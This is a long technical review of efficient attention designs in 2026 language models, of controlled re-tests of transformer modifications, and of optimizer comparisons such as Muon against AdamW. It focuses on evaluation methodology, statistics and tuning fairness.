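It is harder to say how much KDA added to K3's abilities. Kimi reports an improvement in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over the previous model, but this figure covers all the changes to architecture, training and data. Adoption by a competitor is better evidence that the method itself is useful. Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, combines KDA with other forms of attention.

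A hybrid with full attention in a quarter of its layers can reduce the computation spent comparing tokens by at most a factor of four, so those layers still account for most of the computation on long enough texts. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) demonstrated this on two Qwen3.5 models, which have this kind of hybrid design. It made only the full-attention layers sparse, without retraining, and the models processed a 512,000-token prompt 2.3 to 2.4 times as fast.

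### Sparse attention that learns where to look

The early sparse patterns were fixed in advance. DeepSeek's sparse attention, introduced in its V3.2 model in 2025, selects positions separately for each query. A small component called an indexer, which uses little compute, scores all the earlier positions, and ordinary softmax attention then runs only on the highest-scoring ones. The model keeps every earlier token, so a token skipped for one query can still be selected for a later one, whereas a fixed-size memory loses information permanently. However, the indexer can still miss a relevant token.

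MiniMax adopted the same principle a few months after returning to full attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. The indexer gives each block the score of its best-matching token. Each query attends to 16 blocks (at most 2,048 tokens), always including the block that contains it.

Each block is either selected or skipped, so gradient descent cannot train the selection directly. Lai and colleagues therefore train the indexer separately to predict how the main attention distributes its weight. The model uses full attention for the first training steps to give the indexer training data before the indexer starts selecting blocks.

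The indexer still scans the whole text, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. With 16 query heads for each indexer head and vectors of equal length, it needs 1/32 of the computation of full attention. At a million tokens, reading the selected blocks adds about 1/256. The total is 28.4 times less computation than full attention, which matches the reduction Lai and colleagues report. Longer texts could bring the reduction closer to 32 times, but no higher.

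They tested the design on a 109-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. It performed on par with full attention overall, though they acknowledge that it still lags in retrieval from long texts. At a million tokens, it processed prompts 14.2 times as fast as full attention and generated text 7.6 times as fast. MiniMax then used the method in 57 of the 60 layers of its M3 model, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). The company had moved from mostly linear attention to full attention to sparse attention within about a year and a half.

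DeepSeek went further in V4 by compressing the text before searching it. Some layers merge every few tokens into one entry with learned weights and let each query select among the entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. Because merging loses detail, both kinds of layer also attend to the most recent tokens uncompressed. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that attend to a cache compressed 128 to 1. At that ratio, a million tokens become about 8,000 entries.

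For each new token at that length, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the operations and 10% of the stored keys and values that V3.2 needs. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the saving over full attention is larger. Storing and computing with fewer bits per number also contributed to the saving.

### What leading models use in late 2026

On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 93 days behind the best public closed models. K3.1 Pro has no full-attention layers. It keeps K3's 69 linear-attention layers and replaces the 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which selects up to 2,048 tokens per query.

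| Model | Released | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | Full in all 62 layers |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2026 | Sparse in 57 of 60 layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | Compressed and sparse in 21 layers, heavily compressed in 20 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Linear in 69 layers, full in 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Sliding window in 2 layers, compressed and sparse in 38 |
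| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Linear in 69 layers, sparse in 24 |

The layer counts come from the developers' reports and published configurations, including *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). State-space models have had a smaller role. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combines Mamba layers with attention, but no model in the table uses Mamba. KDA is closely related to it, however.

The developers of the strongest closed models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, do not publish their architectures, so outsiders do not know whether these models use any of these methods. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss mixes sliding-window and full-attention layers. The company therefore considered such a hybrid good enough to release in 2025, but its best products may use something else. A long input limit or a low price is also weak evidence that a model uses these methods, because a company can offer both through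 better chips and software, or by accepting a loss.

### Which methods failed, and whether lower cost is capability

As of December 2026, Linformer, Reformer and Performer have failed as replacements for full attention, and none of the models in the table uses them. Their aims have had more success through other mechanisms. DeepSeek merges keys and values, as Linformer did, but across neighbouring tokens rather than the whole text. Its indexer searches for likely matches before attention runs, as Reformer's hashing did. These similarities alone do not show that the older methods led to the newer ones.

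Linear attention is different because its development is documented, from the 2020 version through DeltaNet to KDA. Someone who dismissed the idea in 2023 because of Performer's results would have been wrong, even though they would have judged Performer itself correctly. If attention that needs less compute counts as a gain in capability, a regulator who left this research alone because it seemed harmless would have made a false negative.

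The case against counting these methods as an advance in frontier capability is that they are mostly designed to match full attention, not beat it. Sun asked whether anyone would bother with linear or sparse attention if compute were unlimited, and described the effort as a race to save compute. The methods save little on short texts, and they can reduce a model's accuracy enough for users to notice.

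But compute is limited, which is why compute-equivalent gain counts a saving as progress. The gain from efficient attention depends more on the length of the text than on the size of the model. In the example above, it is at most 1.08 at 2,048 tokens and 44 at a million. Models now spend much of their time on long texts, because they reason at length before answering and work as agents through hundreds of steps. DeepSeek argues that full attention uses so much compute that it limits how far developers can extend this kind of reasoning. If so, efficient attention makes a model more capable at any realistic budget, even when it doesn't improve the quality of its short answers.

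The size of that contribution is still unknown. Measuring it would require comparing two frontier-scale models, one with full attention and one without, trained and run on the same budget, on tasks that need long texts. The 109-billion-parameter test by Lai and colleagues comes closest, but it held the training data fixed instead of using the savings to improve the model.

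## Re-tests of transformer modifications under equal conditions

Training two frontier-scale models to test each proposed change would cost too much. Re-tests use small models so that researchers can try dozens of changes and count how many help. Narang and colleagues published a re-test of transformer modifications in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues published another in May 2026 with larger models and newer methods. Most of the changes they tested were ordinary published improvements that never got as much attention as capsule networks.

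### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

By 2021, researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, yet widely used models still looked much like the 2017 design. Narang and colleagues suggested that the original design might have been nearly perfect, or that the changes might help only in the settings where their inventors had tested them.

To find out, they programmed more than 40 modifications in a single software library at Google. Their main comparison has 51 variants, counting each version of an idea separately, and a baseline with 223 million parameters. They first trained each model to fill in missing passages in about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on three tasks: language understanding, summarisation and answering factual questions from memory. They also trained each design from scratch to translate English into German.

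The researchers used the same data and training settings for every variant, except that ReZero and Fixup, two methods for stabilising training, got a different optimizer because they did so badly with the standard one. Nearly every variant matched the baseline in either parameters or operations. The Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly, was an exception and used about four times the baseline's operations. To measure noise, the researchers ran the first eighth of training five times for every variant. The baseline's loss at that point averaged 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

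At the end of training, 15 of the 51 variants had a lower loss than the baseline. Only six of those also beat it on all four tasks:

| Variant | Parameters (millions) | Final loss | Understanding | Summarisation | Questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| GeGLU | 223 | 1.792 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| ReGLU | 223 | 1.803 | 76.2 | 18.4 | 24.9 | 27.0 |
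| SwiGLU | 223 | 1.789 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| RMS normalisation | 223 | 1.821 | 75.5 | 17.9 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Mixture of experts | 648 | 1.785 | 74.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 1.758 | 75.4 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 26.8 |

In the feed-forward part of each layer, the baseline uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GeGLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU instead compute two lists of numbers, pass one through an activation function, and multiply the lists entry by entry. RMS normalisation is a simpler way of rescaling the numbers that flow through the network. A mixture of experts, such as the Switch Transformer, contains many feed-forward parts, but each token uses only some of them, so the model gains parameters with hardly any extra computation.

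Narang and colleagues sorted the successful changes into three groups. Some were minor, some added parameters or slowed the model down, and some came from the same software library used for the re-test. The last group raises the suspicion that methods may do best in the library where they were developed. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the re-test, had helped develop five of the six variants in the table, all except RMS normalisation. But at least some of the gains held up elsewhere. By 2026, SwiGLU and RMS normalisation were standard in open models such as Llama and Qwen, and both were part of the baseline that Zhao and colleagues tried to improve.

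The researchers also repeated most of the comparison with a different method of encoding each word's position in the text. All six variants again had a lower loss than the baseline, but only GeGLU, SwiGLU and the Switch Transformer still beat it on all three tasks in this second round. The researchers also tested using the same table of word vectors for the decoder's input and output, which lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.827 in the first round but raised it from 1.865 to 1.871 in the second. These differences are small, but they show that a modest gain can depend on an unrelated part of the model.

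### Why so few changes helped

Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for their result. Their software might have been unusual, but one of the transformer's inventors had created it, and it had produced record results. Their tasks might have been unrepresentative, but they covered most common uses of transformers. They might have programmed some methods incorrectly, so they contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, all confirming that the code was right. The fourth explanation was that the methods needed different training settings, which the researchers examined in one case study.

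They found it most plausible that modifications often do not transfer between implementations and applications, which was the fifth explanation. This nearly restates the result, because it doesn't identify which implementation details a gain depends on, but it does fit how few of the methods had caught on. They recommended that inventors try a new method in several unrelated codebases and on many tasks, keep the settings fixed as far as possible, and report the average and spread of repeated runs.

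### Nineteen newer changes

Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested 19 newer methods on a model like Meta's Llama. Their paper counts 20, but that includes the unmodified baseline. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens with the same settings, then evaluated it on 12 benchmarks.

The three baseline runs averaged 48.29% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.208 percentage points. The researchers expressed every other result as a number of these standard deviations:

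z = (accuracy − 48.29) / 0.208

Softpick, a replacement for softmax, had the highest accuracy at 49.22%, about 4.5 standard deviations above the baseline. Six methods scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between.

For each method, the researchers also calculated a p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from the baseline if the method had no effect. They then multiplied it by 19, the number of methods tested. Five methods that scored worse than the baseline remained below the usual limit of 0.05, so their failures are unlikely to be bad luck. Of the methods that scored better, only Softpick and HybridNorm did. HybridNorm's training later collapsed at 3 billion parameters, which left Softpick. A milder correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries instead of the chance of making any,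 accepts five of the better methods. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the criterion:

| Criterion | Improvements that pass | Share of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| More than two standard deviations above the baseline | 6 | 32% |
| Limited share of false discoveries | 5 | 26% |
| p-value below 0.05 after multiplying by 19 | 2 | 11% |
| The same, and stable training at 3 billion parameters | 1 | 5% |

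Results also depend on the baseline. GeGLU clearly beat the ReLU baseline in 2021 but scored only 0.05 points above the 2026 baseline, which already contained the very similar SwiGLU. It counts as a failure in the newer study, although the method is as good as before. As useful methods become standard, later proposals have to beat a stronger baseline.

### Picking winners from noisy results

If a method has no effect, a test at the 5% level still produces a false alarm one time in 20. With 19 independent tests of useless methods, the chance of at least one false alarm is

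1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

Someone who tried 19 useless methods and published only the best would typically report a gain, because the highest of 19 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.84 standard deviations above the mean. Here that gain would be 0.38 points, or about 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1 that Zhao and colleagues use.

One method in the study, Softmax-Cap, comes close to demonstrating this. It limits attention scores to between −50 and 50, but Zhao and colleagues say the scores almost never reach those limits in their models. The change therefore does almost nothing, yet it scored 0.25 points above the baseline average.

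But luck is unlikely to explain all six of the better results. Out of 19 useless methods, fewer than one on average would score more than two standard deviations above the baseline. Several of the six are probably real improvements, though one run of each is not enough to tell which.

A strict correction reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A method has to beat the baseline by about 0.63 points to pass the corrected test, and one with a real gain of half a point would pass only about 27% of the time. A method that fails is therefore unproven, but it may still work.

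The z-scores also treat the standard deviation as exactly known, although three runs estimate it poorly. For HybridNorm, the standard test of one new run against three gives a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. Pooling all nine repeated runs, which cover the baseline, Softpick and a method called QK-Norm, gives a better estimate of the spread and lowers HybridNorm's p-value to about 0.013, or 0.24 after multiplying by 19. Its success was therefore doubtful even before it failed in the larger model. The noise may also be underestimated, because the paper's main text states that the repeated runs differed in both starting parameters and data order, but an appendix states that the order stayed the same.

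The evidence for Softpick is stronger because it had three runs, and a separate test comparing them with the three baseline runs gives p = 0.0053. Zhao and colleagues argue that this figure needs no correction for the number of methods they tried, which would be right if they had chosen Softpick in advance. But they describe it as the strongest method of its kind, which suggests that they chose it after seeing its first result. Correcting the figure by multiplying it by 19 gives about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

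The correction may be too harsh, because only the first run could have influenced the choice. The two later runs scored 49.05% and 49.31%, and both beat every baseline run. A lucky result usually shrinks when repeated, but this gain did not, so it is probably real under these conditions. The researchers also combined separate tests for the 12 benchmarks, which gave p = 0.0044. Positive correlation between benchmark results makes the combined p-value too small, so the researchers were wrong to call this method conservative when results are correlated.

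### What happened at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline and 12 of the modified models at 3 billion parameters. Three of the modified models broke down during training. Two that had clearly failed at the smaller size failed again. The other seven, chosen because they looked promising, all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best combined QK-Norm and GeGLU. At 1.2 billion parameters, its difference from the baseline had not been statistically significant, even before correction.

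These gains would be substantial. The baseline improved by 1.6 points when it grew from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, with the same amount of training text. But the researchers trained the larger baseline only once, so all seven comparisons depend on a single run, and one unlucky run would make every other model look good. If all eight models were equally good, the baseline would come last one time in eight, compared with 1 in 128 if the seven comparisons were independent coin flips.

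The size of the gap makes bad luck less likely. The baseline was 0.9 points behind the weakest of the seven, while the seven differed from one another by less than 0.8. The training settings may also have suited the baseline less well at the larger size. The researchers trained both sizes with the same learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. The three best models all used QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys before attention compares them and can make training more stable. A better-tuned baseline might have closed some of the gap.

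Two more baseline runs, each taking about three days, would have done much to rule out bad luck. Without them, the paper's conclusion that most modifications do not transfer is safest read as a claim that most did not pass its strictest tests. The results at 3 billion parameters suggest that most of the methods that looked promising at the smaller size do help.

### Whether the re-test used the published methods

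Softpick's success has a further complication, because Zhao and colleagues tested a different formula from the one its inventors proposed. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, wanted to fix a side effect of softmax. The weights in ordinary attention have to sum to 1, so a part of the model that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. This goes along with extremely large numbers inside the network, which make it harder to store and run the model with fewer bits per number. Softpick allows weights of exactly zero and sums below 1:

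softpick(x)ᵢ = max(exp(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |exp(xⱼ) − 1|

Zhao and colleagues instead computed ordinary softmax weights and subtracted the average weight, 1/n, from each:

max(softmax(x)ᵢ − 1/n, 0)

For three words with scores of 2, 1 and −1, the results differ considerably:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Softpick as published | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.93 |
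| Formula in the re-test | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

The published formula drops words with scores of zero or less, while the one in the re-test drops words with below-average weight. Zhao and colleagues describe theirs as a variant from the original paper. But the similar variant in that paper drops words with negative scores and applies softmax to the rest, which would give weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

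Zuhri and colleagues found the published version about as good as softmax at 340 million parameters, but worse on every benchmark they used at 1.8 billion. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the larger model's accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% with softmax. They suspected that too many attention heads had become inactive. At the end of training, 21% of the heads in the larger model produced almost no output, compared with 9% in the smaller one.

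The only method that passed every test in the 2026 study therefore differs from the one its inventors published. The published version lost to softmax at a size between the two that Zhao and colleagues used. Their formula may be a useful accidental discovery, but in that case no published method passed every test.

Hyper-connections failed in the re-test, but Zhao and colleagues tested only part of the method. The shared software gave modifications no access to a layer's input, so the researchers left out the mixing of streams before each layer and simplified the mixing after it. They suggest that the full method may need enormous models, and attribute the original positive result to one with 671 billion parameters. But *Hyper-Connections* (2024) reports gains in models a hundredth of that size. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.0% in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, and a mixture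 of experts scored higher on all seven benchmarks, by 2.2 points on average. The omitted mixing is therefore at least as good an explanation for the failure as model size, especially since DeepSeek later adopted a modified form of hyper-connections.

The re-test also used a simplified version of Selective Attention, one of the six promising methods. The original passes information about which words to ignore from one layer to the next, while the re-tested version worked it out separately in each layer. Rebuilding many methods inside one program makes the comparison fairer in some ways, but it also encourages researchers to simplify each method to fit the program. Asking the inventors to check the code, as Narang and colleagues did, could have caught some of these differences.

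### When loss and task scores disagree

Researchers often judge whether a method works by its training loss and validation loss, because these are easy to measure. In the 2021 study, variants with a lower loss usually did better on tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.87 for language understanding, 0.80 for summarisation and 0.69 for factual questions.

Some variants did not fit the pattern. Transparent attention, which adds weighted shortcuts between layers, ended with a loss only 2% above the baseline's. It scored 54.3 on language understanding, compared with the baseline's 71.7, but translated slightly better than the baseline when trained from scratch.

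Loss can hide such failures because it is an average over all words, and most words are fairly easy to predict from the few before them. A model may become unable to look up a name from earlier in the text and still predict nearly everything else. If one word in 33 needs such a look-up and the loss on those words rises by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.06.

In the re-test by Zhao and colleagues, sigmoid attention's loss rose by about this much, from 2.489 to 2.547, while its accuracy fell by 16 points. A method called SSMax had a similar mismatch, with a loss 3.0% higher and accuracy 6 points lower. Attention residuals, which let each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers, also lost 6 points, but their loss was 13% higher and gave a clear warning. (Moonshot has reported gains from this method in much larger models.)

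The researchers attribute the failure of sigmoid attention to its inability to concentrate on one word. Softmax divides a fixed total weight among the words, whereas sigmoid weights each word separately. As evidence, they report that accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero on LAMBADA and by 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 benchmarks. These figures cannot be right, because they would lower the average by at most 11 points, which is less than the reported drop. The model seems to have failed at nearly everything, since its average of 32% is close to what guessing would give on benchmarks that are mostly multiple choice.

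A likelier cause is the way Zhao and colleagues implemented the method. They calculated each weight as

sigmoid(score + b) / n

where n is the length of the text and b is a learned number that starts at zero. The sigmoid never exceeds 1, so in a text of 1,024 tokens no word can get a weight above 1/1,024, however relevant it is. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, do not divide by n. They set b to −log n, which gives ordinary words a weight of about 1/n but still lets a word with a score of 10 reach 0.96.

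With that formula, sigmoid attention matched softmax. At 1 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, Ramapuram and colleagues measured average accuracies of 49.5% for sigmoid and 49.4% for softmax, and sigmoid was slightly ahead on LAMBADA. With texts of 4,096 tokens, sigmoid fell a point behind until they added an extra normalisation step. At 7 billion parameters, with that step in both models, sigmoid scored 59.6% against 59.0% for softmax. Their models also encoded word positions differently, so the formula may not be the only reason for the contrast. But the 16-point drop is weak evidence about the method they published.

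The mismatch between loss and accuracy may have come from the implementation. The validation texts were all 1,024 tokens long, while many benchmark questions are much shorter. If the software set n to the length of each question, a 64-token question would have produced weights 16 times as large as in training. The validation loss would have stayed normal while the answers became useless. SSMax also depends on length, because it multiplies the attention scores by log n. This explanation is untested, but measuring the loss on short texts would be an easy way to check it.

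The loss would not have been entirely misleading either. When Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline on two different kinds of chip, the losses differed by 0.015. Sigmoid attention's loss was worse than the baseline's by almost four times that much, so a careful reader would have ranked it below the baseline and only underestimated how much worse it was. Examples such as transparent attention and the Funnel Transformer, from the larger comparison by Tay and colleagues, still make a good general case for testing models on tasks.

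### Fixed settings or separate tuning

Both studies gave nearly all methods the same training settings. Narang and colleagues argued that a useful improvement should work without much adjustment. They added that if the settings were the problem, a few methods would probably have happened to suit them. Zhao and colleagues argued that tuning each method separately would make it impossible to tell whether a gain came from the method or the tuning.

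But shared settings can favour the baseline, because researchers developed them over years of work with ordinary transformers. LayerScale, for example, multiplies each layer's output by learned numbers that start at 0.0001. It lost 0.9 points in the 2026 study, but its inventors had adjusted their other settings to suit that small starting value. Zuhri and colleagues also used softmax's settings when they tested Softpick at 1.8 billion parameters, where it failed, and they list this as a limitation.

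Narang and colleagues' case study of the Universal Transformer gives some idea of how much tuning can matter. Early in training, the model had a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. The researchers tried 25 other configurations, and only two had a lower loss than the first. The best reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap to the baseline.

This result gives each side some support. Most of the tuning didn't help, and the method still lost the comparison. But tuning lowered the loss by 0.135, more than twice the gain from SwiGLU at the same stage of training, and an effect that large could easily hide a real improvement or create a false one. The successful configurations also reapplied the model's layer 2 times instead of 16, so they helped partly by removing what made the Universal Transformer distinctive.

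Testing with fixed settings shows whether a developer could add a method to an existing system and benefit at once, while tuning each method separately shows what it can do after more work. The second matters more for predicting a method's eventual effect on frontier models, since their developers can do that work for a promising idea. One compromise is to give every method, including the baseline, the same amount of tuning, as *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* did for optimizers. For architectures, this takes a lot of compute. A single run at 1.2 billion parameters took Zhao and colleagues about 16 hours on eight chips, so 25 runs for each of their 20 configurations would have taken about 64,000 chip-hours instead of 2,600.

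## Re-tests of optimizers and of methods in other fields

Most changes to the transformer failed under equal conditions, perhaps because the transformer is unusually hard to improve. But researchers have run similar re-tests on optimizers and on methods for generating images, shrinking networks, comparing images and recommending products, and most of those methods also did worse than their inventors had claimed. The optimizer Muon was one of them, but it still spread to several of the largest open models.

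### What an optimizer does

The simplest optimizer multiplies each parameter's gradient g by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from the parameter. Adam, the usual choice for years, keeps running averages of the gradient and its square. AdamW also shrinks every parameter w a little at each step, which researchers call weight decay:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

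Dividing by √v makes the step sizes similar across parameters. If one parameter's gradient stays at 10 and another's at 0.1, m/√v is about 1 for both. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The experimenter has to choose all five settings (η, β₁, β₂, ε and λ), so it is easy to compare optimizers unfairly.

### Fifteen optimizers and a competition

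In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) listed more than a hundred optimizers and tested 15 popular ones, including Adam. They tried each on eight problems, with four learning rate schedules and four tuning budgets, which ranged from one run with default settings to 75 runs with varied settings. The study took 53,760 training runs.

Schmidt and colleagues found that no optimizer was best on all their test problems, and that newer methods did not consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one. Results varied about as much between optimizers as they did when the researchers re-tuned a single optimizer or re-ran it with new seeds. But the models were small, and none was a transformer.

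A working group of the industry body MLCommons argued in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) that progress had stalled because researchers had no convincing way to compare training methods. The group created the AlgoPerf benchmark. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of the first competition. The organisers timed how quickly each entry reached a target score on each of eight tasks, using identical machines. One category allowed every entry five tuning attempts per task, and the organisers repeated the whole process five times. The other category allowed no outside tuning.

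The competition drew 18 submissions, and 15 appear in the published results. Five of the ten in the first category beat the baseline, as did one of the five in the second. Distributed Shampoo won the first category. It was about 28% faster than the baseline on average and did well on most of the eight tasks, though it was the fastest entry on only two. Schedule Free AdamW won the second category and was about 8% faster than its baseline. Scoring all the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, which helps explain why such tests are rare.

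### Claimed and measured speedups

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* tested ten alternatives to AdamW on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers began with settings close to those the optimizers' inventors had used. They then varied one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no further change did. For the largest models, they predicted the best settings from those found for smaller models. When they ran a full search for AdamW at the largest size, the predicted settings gave a loss at most 0.003 higher than the best settings found.

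They defined speedup as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer used. The table gives the results for five methods with published claims.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | little or none | not tested |
| MARS | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
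| Cautious AdamW | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
| SOAP | 1.4 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |

SOAP's inventors tuned their baseline separately, and their claim was the closest to the measured value. Sophia's inventors also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than normal.

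At 1.2 billion parameters, the faster optimizers no longer improved downstream accuracy, which averaged 67.2% for AdamW and 67.0% for Muon. The researchers extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They also warned against judging optimizers partway through training, because the ranking can change when the learning rate falls, usually toward the end of a run.

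### How an under-tuned baseline creates a gain

Changing only the learning rate in a popular training recipe based on GPT-3 made AdamW up to twice as fast at training a 100-million-parameter model. Many inventors had claimed the same speedup for their new optimizers.

An invented example shows how a new method can get credit for such a gain. Suppose "NewOpt" is just AdamW with every step four times as large. AdamW's final loss depends on its learning rate as follows:

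loss = 3.00 + 0.02 · (log₂(η / 0.004))²

1. The inventors take a learning rate of 0.001 from an earlier paper and use it for both methods.
2. This is a quarter of AdamW's best value, so AdamW ends with a loss of 3.00 + 0.02 · 2² = 3.08.
3. NewOpt takes steps four times as large, so it behaves like AdamW with a learning rate of 0.004 and reaches 3.00.
4. If doubling the training text lowers AdamW's loss by 0.08, AdamW needs twice as much text to catch up. The inventors report a speedup of 2.
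5. Someone else tunes AdamW, finds that 0.004 works best, and also reaches 3.00. The speedup disappears.

If NewOpt also had a real advantage of 0.01 in loss, the inventors would report a speedup of 2^(0.09/0.08), or about 2.2. The true speedup would be 2^(0.01/0.08), or about 1.09.

Similar optimizers can need very different settings, so comparing them with the same settings can be unfair. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

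*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measured this effect for a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both used the same settings, the variant had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52 over ordinary Muon. Those settings were too strong for both, but they were further from the best ones for ordinary Muon. After Xin tuned both, the gain fell to 1.03.

The variant still won all four paired comparisons after tuning, and its remaining advantage in loss grew by about 40% as the models became eight times larger. An idea can therefore be useful even if most of its reported gain comes from poor tuning of the baseline. But the largest of these models used only 15 million parameters per token, and Xin ran each setting just once at the larger sizes.

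### Muon in late 2026

AdamW rescales each parameter separately, while Muon treats a layer's parameters as a table and evens out the directions in which the table changes. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the running average of its gradients is a table M with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). If the gradients stay the same, AdamW moves all four parameters by about the same amount, which changes only how the layer responds to the sum of its inputs. M also contains a signal about the difference between the inputs, but it is a hundred times weaker than the signal about their sum. Muon's step is proportional to a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives the sum and the difference equal weight.

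In general, one can write M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ. An exact calculation would be slow, so the standard software scales M down to get a table X and then repeats this step five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

In the example, the two strengths are about 1 and 0.01 after scaling, and after five rounds both are about 0.70.

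Several leading developers have adopted Muon. The developers of the PyTorch library cite Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) and GLM-5 (744 billion) as examples, and Xin adds Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 (2.8 trillion). DeepSeek uses Muon for most of V4 but keeps AdamW for some parts, including the word vectors and the output layer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a refinement that updates each attention head's queries and keys separately, and reports that work on GLM-5 and Kimi K3 confirmed its advantage.

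Estimates of Muon's gain differ. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again measured a speedup of about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also found that the gain shrinks as models grow. But *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a 1.55-fold compute saving that stayed roughly constant over the range tested. Tuning could explain part of the disagreement, because differences in AdamW tuning can shift the measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3, according to *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026).

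Wen and colleagues also kept the gain from shrinking by replacing weight decay with a rule that fixes the overall size of each parameter table and of each update. This raised Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters to between 1.2 and 1.3. At 8 billion parameters, the modified version ended with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports larger comparisons by NVIDIA, using models with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and models with 72 billion trained on 1 trillion. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW. Muon also kept working well with very large batches, where the model processes more text between updates, while AdamW got worse. Large batches let developers spread training over more chips.

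Downstream results were mixed. At 72 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon averaged higher than the one trained with AdamW on coding (63.5% vs. 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% vs. 84.0%). Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates between the optimizers by matching the size of their updates, rather than tuning each optimizer separately. The 2025 study had predicted that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues' results show no sign of this, but their models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so they do not test the prediction directly.

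Muon's extra computation can cancel its advantage in small models. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on language and image models with up to 34 million parameters. With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language, because more than half of Muon's training time went into the optimizer. In larger models with well-written software, the extra time can be under 10%.

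The choice of optimizer may also affect later training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models first trained with AdamW perform better after fine-tuning than those first trained with Muon if the initial training used enough text. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports a conflicting result for 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on eight times the usual amount of text for their size. The models first trained with Muon scored higher on all three tests of mathematics and coding, whichever optimizer the researchers used for fine-tuning.

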